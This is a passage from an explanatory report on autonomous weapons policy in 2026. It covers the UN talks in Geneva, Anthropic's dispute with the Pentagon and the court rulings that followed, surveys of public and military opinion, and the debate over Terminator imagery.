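Critics object that the existing rules assume there is someone who can apply them. Suppose the swarm finds a fuel lorry parked beside a crowded bus. Destroying the lorry might justify some danger to the passengers if it supplies a column that is about to attack a town, but not if the column has already surrendered. A drone may identify the lorry correctly but lack the information to judge its importance to the battle, and the commander who has that information isn't watching. The UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can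 make such complex assessments, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026).

An American lawyer could answer that the drone doesn't have to judge proportionality, because the commander judges it for the attack as a whole, as she would before an artillery barrage. This is a strong answer as long as the conditions she judged still hold when the weapon explodes. A shell lands within a minute or two, near where the crew aimed it, but the swarm may select a target fifty minutes later. The disagreement is about how much time and ground a single human judgment can cover, and existing law gives no figure for either.

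Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert talks in Geneva, told Reuters that supporters of new rules also see a gap in accountability, because the law places duties on states and individuals, not machines. If the swarm hits the bus, the commander's country is still responsible. But a court would normally convict her of a war crime only if she had a guilty state of mind, and she may not have had one if she relied on excellent test results and a clear picture of the zone. The same can happen when an ordinary missile malfunctions, but autonomy would probably make such cases more common.

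### What Washington and Moscow took out

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

In den Bosch's group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to agree on "elements" of a possible future instrument. His draft combined the two rival words by calling for "context appropriate human judgment and control". The Stop Killer Robots coalition welcomed wording that people can't transfer responsibility to machines (*Box V*, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) praised the draft's structure, which prohibited some weapons and regulated others. But the draft didn't ban weapons that target people, according to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* by Article 36, a British campaign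 group that considers such a ban critical.

On 4 September, the last day, it was unclear whether the group would agree on anything (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Reuters). The group adopted a report that night, but with large cuts. On 26 September, the Washington Post described the final session, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). According to IANS's fuller summary of the Post's account, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document after officials had switched off the UN cameras and asked outside observers to leave. The two delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had.

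The main changes that the Post and Human Rights Watch describe were these:

| Subject | Earlier draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Targets that AI identifies | A person reviews them before an attack | No such requirement |
| How the weapon behaves | Predictable and reliable | Both words removed |
| Understanding a decision afterwards | Explainable and traceable | Both ideas removed |
| Ethics | Users take ethical considerations into account | Removed |
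| Stages of a weapon's life | References to design and development | References removed |
| Body of law | International law in general | Only the law of war |
| Human role | Control and judgment | Kept, as a requirement for obeying the law |

The Post relied on three people familiar with the session and on documents it had seen. The US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not respond to its questions. Its general account is well supported. Human Rights Watch independently reported most of the cuts and also blamed Russia and the United States, among others. Austria complained at the September meeting that "a few delegations", which it didn't name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. But Human Rights Watch doesn't mention the review of AI-identified targets, so the report that this review was deleted, the most striking of the cuts, rests on the Post's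 reporting.

In den Bosch said that even after the cuts, the document still requires people to be able to understand how they will use a weapon and what effects to expect in different circumstances, which covers part of what "predictable" meant. The American delegation praised the paragraphs on control and judgment as critical advances, although the Pentagon had deleted several references to "control" from its own directive in 2023. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply the two concepts.

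The deleted words include "reliable" and "traceable," two of the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI. The diplomats probably objected to giving other governments a say in what "reliable" means, not to reliable weapons themselves. That would fit the general American preference for standards that the Pentagon interprets for itself.

### "Develop" instead of "negotiate"

Human Rights Watch reported that by September, 76 countries supported moving to negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, making up 55% of its members. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument for the review conference of 16 to 20 November. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the push for binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which drew on Reuters.

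The conference ran into the early hours of 21 November and ended in a compromise. Governments gave the expert group two years to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

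Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair. For the first time, the group has the job of producing an instrument and a deadline for doing so, but the same countries will still be able to block a binding one in 2028.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty in another forum. The International Committee of the Red Cross pointed out after the conference that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in an October vote in a UN General Assembly committee. A treaty adopted by majority would escape the veto but bind only the countries that joined. South Africa, South Korea and India warned in September against splitting the work between forums.

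The countries' positions are some evidence against the argument that American restraint would bind only Americans. China told the September meeting that it supported further rules and a mandate acceptable to everyone. That vague statement commits it to very little, but the reports from November don't list it among the opponents. Ukraine depends on drones to fight Russia, yet it was among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). So even during a major war, it did not see a treaty as an obvious threat to its survival.

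### Anthropic's two exceptions

While diplomats argued over a treaty, Anthropic tried to set a limit by contract. It had a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Claude had also become part of the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to find targets. GZERO Media reports that language models allowed the military to process five times as many targets a day.

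The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, wording Hegseth had called for in his January memo. Anthropic accepted this with two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026, and the Pentagon gave the company until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to drop the exceptions. Officials threatened to cancel the contract, to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force it to cooperate.

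In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused, arguing that surveillance on such a scale was incompatible with democratic values and that, where it was legal, the law hadn't caught up with AI. For example, the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

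He objected to fully autonomous weapons on different grounds. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but said it had not accepted. So Anthropic's limit on weapons was fixed only for the time being, unlike the permanent ban many campaigners want on machines that target people.

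Earlier on the day of Amodei's refusal, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said that the military had no interest in either use. *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Parnell called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and wrote that the department did not want AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But he wrote that the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, and warned that Anthropic could jeopardise critical operations.

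The Pentagon has a point about who should decide, because voters can replace a president but not the head of a software company. A commander also needs to know before an operation whether the software will do its job. Amodei agreed that the military makes military decisions. He wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that his exceptions covered broad types of use and gave Anthropic no role in particular operations. Sellers often attach conditions, and a buyer who dislikes them can buy from someone else.

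Parnell's assurance was also narrow. He could sincerely disclaim any interest in weapons without human involvement while his department bought what Amodei was objecting to. By the Pentagon's reasoning, a human was involved because the commander who cleared the swarm decided when, where and why to use it. Amodei was talking about weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and attack of targets, which the swarm does once it is in the air.

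### "No LLM, anywhere"

Anthropic's most notable defender was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general. He had led Project Maven, the drone-footage programme that Google left in 2018 after its staff protested, and was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. In *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*, Marcus reprinted Shanahan's statement that "No LLM [large language model], anywhere, in its current form" should be considered for a fully autonomous lethal weapon. Shanahan called the idea "ludicrous".

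He added that, at least in theory, Directive 3000.09 wouldn't allow it without sufficient human oversight, according to the longer extract in Briefly's *Here's what smart people are saying about Anthropic's public spat*. If he is right, Anthropic was asking the Pentagon to promise something its own policy already required. But the Pentagon can change the directive or, for urgent needs, waive parts of it, whereas it can't change or waive a supplier's refusal.

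Shanahan was giving an opinion based on his experience as an officer, and he did not cite a test of a language model in a weapon. The phrase "in its current form" limits his claim to the technology as it stood in February 2026. His opinion is still strong evidence about views within the military because, as he said himself, he had every reason to side with the Pentagon. He doesn't share the fear of a machine revolt. Commenting on a book that predicts human extinction from AI, he was sceptical but acknowledged that his scepticism might be "a failure of imagination on my part".

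Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, criticized Anthropic's limits as too narrow. She argued that if its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable to recommend targets, because automation bias will affect the person who approves the recommendations. She also pointed out that Anthropic had made proposals for autonomous drone swarms. Her argument is strongest when the person approving a target has little time or independent information. An analyst who has an afternoon to check one building against other intelligence is a much better safeguard.

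### The break, and OpenAI's contract

On 27 February, President Trump and Hegseth announced they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all Anthropic products out of its systems within 180 days. Anthropic sued on 9 March, according to Small Wars Journal.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon around the time of the break. Its statement, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished, listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. These looked at least as strict as Anthropic's exceptions.

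The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* is looser. It permits "all lawful purposes" but bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department's policy on autonomous weapons requires human judgment, and its drafters deliberately removed the word "control", so the clause, read literally, may forbid very little.

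OpenAI relies on technical limits as well as contract wording. It runs its models only in the cloud, under safety software it operates, and does not supply them for devices such as drones. This would keep an OpenAI model off the commander's thirty drones. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets for drones that had a radio link, unless OpenAI's software detected and blocked the use.

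OpenAI also claimed that the contract locked in the law on autonomous weapons as it stood. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from the contract's published language and 150 years of Supreme Court precedent that this claim appears to be wrong. If the paper is right, OpenAI's limit changes whenever the law or the directive does.

### Two courts, two answers

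The government had used two statutes against Anthropic, and the courts disagreed about the result:

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

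In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no real basis for thinking that the company would sabotage its model. The appeals court did not dispute her conclusions but applied a broader law, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but considered them irrelevant.

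Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited past refusals that Anthropic had since fixed.

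The ruling partly supports the argument that no military would tolerate a disobedient machine, since the Pentagon removed a model it feared might refuse orders. But any disobedience would have come from Anthropic's training, not from a will of Claude's own. Removing Claude also does nothing to prevent the opposite problem, a model that obeys a badly chosen order.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic and warned that companies can't promise to build AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" invites the same Pentagon label, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal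 AI Procurement* reported. A think tank aligned with Trump backed the Pentagon and pointed to Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026).

The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Two days later the court had still not decided whether to grant one, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

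### Does "lawful" differ from "no fully autonomous weapons"?

On paper the difference is plain, because American law and policy allow fully autonomous weapons. Applied to four possible uses of a language model, the terms work out roughly as follows:

| Use | Anthropic's terms | "Any lawful use" |
|---|---|---|
| A model proposes targets and an officer approves each one | Allowed | Allowed |
| A model chooses vehicles in a zone and attacks them without anyone's approval | Forbidden | Allowed if the weapon passes the Pentagon's reviews and the attack obeys the law of war |
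| A model combines purchased data on millions of Americans | Forbidden | Allowed wherever the law permits it |
| A model analyses foreign intelligence | Allowed | Allowed |

In early 2026, the practical difference for weapons was probably small. Amodei said that, as far as Anthropic knew, its exceptions had not slowed the military's use of Claude, and Parnell said the Pentagon didn't want the weapons in question. Neither side has publicly identified a mission that the weapons exception blocked. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, told GZERO Media that the dispute was partly performative on all sides.

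Both sets of terms also allow militaries to use AI to help identify targets, the use with the largest known effect so far. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, American forces identified close to 1,000 targets with help from an Anthropic chatbot, according to a Washington Post report cited by IANS. One officer working without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each target, and ten officers about 14 minutes. A military could use AI on this scale without building a weapon that Anthropic's terms would forbid, though the count doesn't measure how carefully anyone checked the targets.

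A contractual ban on fully autonomous weapons stays in place until both parties agree to drop it. By contrast, what counts as "lawful" changes with the law, and the Pentagon writes much of the policy that determines how its lawyers and officers apply that law. The difference should grow as models become more reliable and the Pentagon builds up its drone forces. Congress could fix the limit in a statute. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, describes a bill that would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI for mass domestic surveillance and also deals with lethal autonomous weapons that have no human involvement. Without such a law, the overdue update of Directive 3000.09 will largely determine what a contract like OpenAI's forbids.

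## What the Terminator image does to public opinion

Defenders of autonomous weapons often blame the public's dislike of them on films and scary language. In a 2013 Forbes article quoted by the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Gregory McNeal wrote that Human Rights Watch relied on "scare tactics" and that the "killer robots meme" was central to its campaign. Pentagon officials have mentioned films mostly to reassure people, as when Robert Work promised in 2016 that nobody was building "Skynet". JASON thought the Pentagon's own use of the word "autonomy" added to the confusion.

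If films explain the opposition, officials have some reason to discount it. Political scientists have tested this in surveys and experiments, mostly with Americans.

### What opponents say they fear

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, polled 1,000 Americans through YouGov in 2013. About 55% opposed autonomous weapons, including nearly 40% who were strongly opposed. She also asked people to explain their answers in their own words.

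She reported in Good Authority that only "a very small number" of opponents mentioned a robot uprising. Three of the four most common themes were humanity, moral conscience and civilians. One person wrote that using such weapons meant "basically washing your hands" of the pain they caused. Others had practical worries, such as terrorists hacking the weapons or a future tyrant turning them on Americans. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops. Hardly anyone thought the weapons might reduce war crimes, although some of their defenders argue this.

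Carpenter (2013), in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons?*, also found that military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed than other people, with active-duty troops the most opposed. This would be evidence against the idea that films cause the opposition, since soldiers have better sources of information about weapons. But only about one American adult in 200 is on active duty, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include about five active-duty troops.

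People don't always know where their opinions come from, either. Someone who grew up watching *The Terminator* might distrust armed machines because of it and sincerely believe the feeling comes from conscience. Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, pointed out that moral attitudes are often unconscious, so they are hard to put into words. An experiment can get around this by changing what people see or hear and checking whether their answers change.

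### Reminding people of films

Carpenter used her 2013 poll to test whether wording affected people's answers. Half the respondents answered questions about "autonomous weapons" in dry military terms, and the other half answered questions about "lethal robots" and "killer robots". The small differences between the two groups' answers were within the margin of error. The name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" didn't change support for a ban campaign either.

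Kevin Young and Carpenter then tested the influence of films, as they explain in Good Authority. They showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that films were fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. Neither the reminder nor the "killer robots" label had a significant effect on views in the sample as a whole.

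But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the difference was larger if they had just answered the questions about films. Young and Carpenter concluded that most Americans' opposition came from legitimate fears about the weapons, and that only devoted fans responded to the films.

With 500 people in each group in the experiment and about 55% opposed, chance alone can produce a gap of 1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 500), or about six percentage points, so a label that added three or four points to the opposition could have gone unnoticed. People also chose for themselves how much science fiction to consume, so the fans may have differed from everyone else to begin with. The label result seems to come from the same survey that Carpenter had already written about, in which case the two reports are a single piece of evidence.

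The experiment's biggest limit is that the people who saw the list of films late had also lived with *The Terminator* for decades. If films had made all Americans equally suspicious of armed machines, the experiment would have shown no difference between the two groups. It is good evidence that campaigners' language didn't create most of the opposition, but weaker evidence that popular culture played no part.

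### How much does accuracy matter?

Michael Horowitz ran another experiment in 2016, before he went to work at the Pentagon. Among American respondents given no special context, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure, according to Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). He told other respondents that the weapons would protect US troops or were more effective than the alternatives, and support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

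Horowitz concluded that opposition to autonomous weapons depended on context, and that it was too early to say the weapons violated the "public conscience". The phrase comes from the Martens Clause, an old provision of the law of war that appeals to humanity and public conscience where no treaty covers a weapon. Campaigners cite the clause to support a ban, so polls have some bearing on their legal argument.

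Carpenter objected that he had asked leading questions, giving people reasons to like the weapons but no scenario in which one went haywire or slaughtered civilians. She also argued that conscience is supposed to hold people back even when they have practical reasons to ignore it, so showing that such reasons sway some people doesn't measure conscience.

Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure it. Carpenter had already found that people opposed the weapons, so he wanted to know how firm that opposition was. He strongly suspected that negative scenarios would only increase it. He acknowledged that his respondents were a convenience sample of people who were easy to recruit, not a representative one.

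Carpenter's question better measures what people thought before anyone tried to persuade them, while Horowitz's is a better guide to what might happen if a government argued for a particular weapon, at least until its opponents answered.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* describes a later experiment that gave people information about civilian casualties. In June 2022, 999 Americans read about a UN-backed force fighting Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. A commander could attack a suspected training camp with a drone flown by a remote pilot, or with one that chose its own target. Respondents said which drone they preferred, after some of them had learned how often each kind mistook civilians for insurgents. The percentages after the first row are rough conversions from the odds ratios in the paper:

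| What respondents learned about mistakes | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Both drones make equally many | about 13% |
| The autonomous drone makes slightly fewer | about 61% |
| The autonomous drone makes far fewer | about 66% |

The jump from 13% to 61% is hard to explain if people mainly fear a Skynet-style revolt, because better aim would make a rebellious machine more dangerous. It makes much more sense if they fear that the drone will kill the wrong person.

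A separate sample of 300 Americans estimated the risk of mistakes at about 55% on average for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. As the paper suggests, films may have contributed to the belief that autonomous drones are more error-prone, even if hardly anyone expects an uprising. This is probably the most plausible remaining version of the claim that films shape public opinion, but the experiment didn't test it.

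Telling people that military officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths did not significantly change their choice. In a separate sample of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but those who thought so were no less likely to prefer the drone. Officials who emphasise that a commander remains responsible may therefore answer an important legal question but persuade few voters.

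About a third of respondents still preferred the human-piloted drone after learning that the autonomous one made far fewer mistakes. Some may have objected on principle, and others may not have believed the figures. The scenario presented the figures as facts from previous operations. In a real debate, the Pentagon would have to persuade people that its figures were right, and it doesn't publish its reviews of autonomous weapons. The respondents also had to choose between two drones, so those who preferred the autonomous one didn't necessarily want anyone to build it.

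The effect also appears outside the United States. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people in much the same way in all four countries, although Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

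### Different questions, different publics

Campaigners usually cite a December 2018 Ipsos poll. According to Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019), 61% of people in 26 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 22% supported them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinated at the time, paid for the poll, which is a reason to read the question carefully. But pollsters without the same interest have also found more opposition than support.

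A much more recent survey appears to show more support for the weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the answers of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, ranging from finding supply routes in satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention, on a scale from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

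The last of these was the least popular in every country, but only in Britain was its average rating, 3.89, below the middle of the scale. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

| Survey | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, 2013, United States | How they felt about autonomous weapons | About 55% opposed |
| Human Rights Watch, December 2018, 26 countries | Weapons that would "select and attack targets without human intervention" | 61% opposed, 22% in favour |
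| Jungherr and colleagues, January 2026, nine countries | A "defense system" that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield" without human intervention | Average rating above the midpoint in eight countries |

The questions in this table differ too much to show that opinion changed between 2018 and 2026. The newer one describes a defensive system on a battlefield, where there should be few civilians, and refers to destroying enemy units, which could be vehicles. The Ipsos question included none of these reassuring details. Jungherr and colleagues admit that an offensive weapon would probably have met more resistance. An average rating also doesn't show whether a majority approves, since a few very enthusiastic people can raise it.

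The 2026 survey asked respondents how strongly they agreed with four warnings about AI. These concerned unemployment, the manipulation of voters, losing control over people's lives, and the possibility that unchecked development could pose an existential threat to humanity. People who agreed more strongly were slightly more supportive of military AI, even of the fully autonomous weapon. If general fear of AI drove opposition to killer robots, they should have been less supportive.

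Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that people who see AI as powerful and dangerous may not want their country to go without it, or that worrying about AI partly reflects a belief that it matters. The results fit both explanations. The survey also groups the existential threat with job losses, so it is only indirect evidence about people who fear extinction.

People who agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, and with two similar statements, were less supportive of the fully autonomous weapon but no less supportive of military AI as a whole. Anthropic made roughly the same distinction in its position on weapons a month later. Ipsos had finished the interviews before that dispute reached its peak, so its results can't be used to tell whether the dispute changed anyone's mind.

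The argument about falling behind rivals does increase support for military AI. In an older Brookings poll, 30% of American internet users wanted AI developed for warfare and 39% didn't. When the question specified that adversaries were already doing so, 45% were in favour and 25% against. *AI on the Battlefield?*, a preprint based on a survey of 2,500 Americans, reports a similar effect for lethal autonomous weapons, and finds that news of allies developing them also raises support. Officials who want public backing would probably gain more by talking about China than by promising that AI won't turn against humans.

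### Slaughterbots

Many campaigners have tried to replace the Terminator with a different picture. In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who had briefed JASON, released a short film called "Slaughterbots". It opens with a fictional product launch, where a cheerful executive shows off a drone that fits in his palm, recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the person's skull. Attackers then use swarms of these drones to murder politicians and students. The drones do exactly what the attackers want and never rebel, and nobody can find out who the attackers are.

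Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, had already separated the two fears in January. He told Motherboard that a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave "all responsible nations" better off, even though he didn't expect AI to threaten humanity's existence in the near term.

Paul Scharre criticised the film in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He accepted that someone could build a small drone that hunts people, but doubted the assumptions behind the film's massacres. Governments would have to mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction and then fail to keep them from terrorists, the terrorists would have to be able to organise an enormous attack, and there would have to be no effective defence. He thought frightening people with such a scenario was a poor way to start a serious discussion.

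Russell, Tegmark and two colleagues replied in the same magazine. They argued mainly that a small group could launch thousands of autonomous drones, because the drones don't each need a person to guide them the way a rifle needs a person to aim it. They also said they had made the film partly to show that autonomous weapons don't have to be humanoid, conscious or evil.

The war in Ukraine has since provided evidence for both sides. Governments now buy small attack drones in huge numbers, which makes a mass supply of them seem more plausible than it did in 2017. But most of these drones still have a human pilot, and armies have found defences that work some of the time, such as jamming and nets. There is no known case of an attack like the ones in the film.

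"Slaughterbots" is still a frightening, one-sided film, so Scharre's complaint about its tone is partly justified. But an official can't answer the film by saying that machines have no will of their own.

### Who benefits from the Terminator?

Suppose a reporter asks a general whether an autonomous drone might kill a family by mistake, and who would be punished if it did. The general says that nobody is building Skynet. This is true and reassuring, but it addresses neither question. Critics of autonomous weapons can argue that the Terminator is useful to officials because a machine revolt is the easiest fear to dismiss, and dismissing it sounds like an answer to the other fears.

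The coverage of JASON's report had this effect, intended or not. Motherboard's article could leave readers feeling better about armed drones, even though JASON itself had doubts about putting neural networks in lethal weapons.

There is less evidence that Pentagon officials deliberately use the Terminator films to deflect attention. Robert Work and General Selva both brought up the films while arguing for human control. The accusation of deflection fits headlines and perhaps some speeches, but not Directive 3000.09, which is mostly about preventing attacks on the wrong targets.

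The opposite complaint is that the film image drowns out useful debate, whoever brings it up. Ed Finn argued a version of this in the New York Times, writing that stories about killer robots influence "the decisions we make" about how AI should operate. A commenter on Carpenter's blog worried that comic-book language would let people with a stake in the weapons belittle the issue. Carpenter replied that campaigners had told her they chose the "killer robots" label mainly to attract the media, which seemed to have worked.

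*The Terminator* also encourages people to look for the wrong danger, a single malevolent computer in charge of everything. *Are We Building 'The Entity'?* finds no evidence for the common belief that the Pentagon is secretly building a single AI commander, and argues that the risk comes from the combined effect of many separate systems. People watching for a computer like the film's Skynet might not notice a program that gives an officer a list of buildings to bomb.

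Still, the public doesn't seem as distracted as this argument implies. The Americans who wrote to Carpenter in their own words said a lot about civilians and conscience and very little about an uprising. If the image crowds out better questions, it probably does so more in newspapers and committee discussions than in the public's thinking, though the polls can't test that.

Scientific American's opinion piece *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?* shows both the problem with the Terminator image and a possible benefit. In it, Tamlyn Hunt asks whether the world is heading for the film's wasteland and answers that "it's happening now". His examples are autonomous drones in Ukraine and Israel's reported use of AI to choose targets in Gaza, neither of which involves machines turning on humanity. But he ends by calling for laws to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions, which is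 sensible whether or not a machine could ever rebel. Readers drawn in by the picture of a skull in a robot's hand would at least have read about a real policy question.

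## Whether the defence establishment still holds the view

Pollsters have asked the public many questions about killer robots. American officers have answered surveys too, but mostly about whether they would trust AI in a war. Nobody seems to have asked a large group of them whether AI could end humanity, so we have to judge the military's view from less direct evidence, such as essays, testimony to Congress and the tasks that Congress has given the Pentagon.

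### Would officers trust AI in a war?

Paul Lushenko, an Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the US Army War College, ran two experiments in October 2023 with officers there and at the Naval War College. Most were aged 36 to 55, and the military will choose future generals and admirals from among them.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an experiment in which each officer read nine short scenarios about a large war against an equally strong opponent. In each, the US Army used a new AI technology, and Lushenko randomly varied nine details, including the technology's accuracy, how much control people kept, how many civilians died and who regulated it. The officers then rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5.

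Lushenko reports average trust on a scale from 0 to 1. On the original scale, fully autonomous technology scored about 3.4, technology that shared control with a person scored 3.7, and the most accurate systems scored 3.8. Trust fell furthest, to 2.9, at the highest number of civilian deaths. International regulation raised trust by almost 0.4 points compared with no regulation, and American regulation raised it by about as much. At least some of the people who would use these weapons apparently see rules as a reason to trust them, whereas American diplomats in Geneva resisted new binding rules.

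One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Lushenko concludes that officers remain sceptical. But even fully autonomous technology scored above the middle of the scale, so "cautious" may be a better word than "sceptical".

The other experiment was more relevant to the fear of losing control. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, told some officers that AI would make battlefield decisions and others that it would make strategic ones, and varied whether a human or a machine oversaw it. Compared with officers who got none of these details, officers had 18.8% less trust in the AI when a machine oversaw its strategic decisions and 10.5% less when a human did.

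Officers were more willing to support machine-supervised AI on the battlefield than to trust it. Lushenko suggests they may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare they have doubts about, because their services' plans already depend on it.

In one of the two experiments, officers who believed that other countries' use of AI forced the United States to follow tended to trust AI more, but in the other, telling officers that China or Russia had adopted the technology did not significantly change their trust in it. The second result is better evidence of cause and effect because Lushenko assigned the information at random. But it concerns only trust, and an officer might want a weapon because China has one, even without trusting it more.

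Lushenko repeated the scenario experiment in November 2023 with nearly 500 university students training to become officers. He reports in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* that they trusted AI more than the older officers did. They were also more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly ones that did the most to accomplish the mission.

Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers in the scenario experiment. A random sample of that size from the whole military would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Lushenko did not pick the officers at random, and he warns that they do not represent the armed forces.

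A bigger problem for the question of existential risk is that Lushenko used "trust" to mean the belief that a technology will reliably perform as expected. An officer could trust a program that plans fuel deliveries and still fear superintelligence, or distrust every targeting program on the market and think talk of extinction is silly. Lushenko mentions the fear of an "AI apocalypse" in his 2023 article, but he didn't measure it. His surveys show that officers care about human control and civilian deaths, but they show almost nothing about what officers think AI might do to humanity.

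### A lieutenant colonel's warning

At least one officer took the danger much more seriously than JASON did. Patrick Sullivan, an Army lieutenant colonel, published "A.I. & the Art of (Machine) War" in War Room, the Army War College's online journal. He was a student in the college's class of 2017 and referred to Barack Obama as a former president, so he probably wrote the article in the first half of 2017. JASON had just advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI modest, but Sullivan wanted the threat from AI to become a permanent part of military strategy, alongside dangers such as nuclear war and epidemics. His argument has five premises.

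He first claimed that superintelligent AI is realistic. If computing power kept growing exponentially, he wrote, within thirty years one desktop computer would probably have more computing power than all the human brains in history combined. He accepted that a powerful computer isn't necessarily intelligent. But a machine that could improve its own program might also get better at making improvements, and repeat the process until it far surpassed people.

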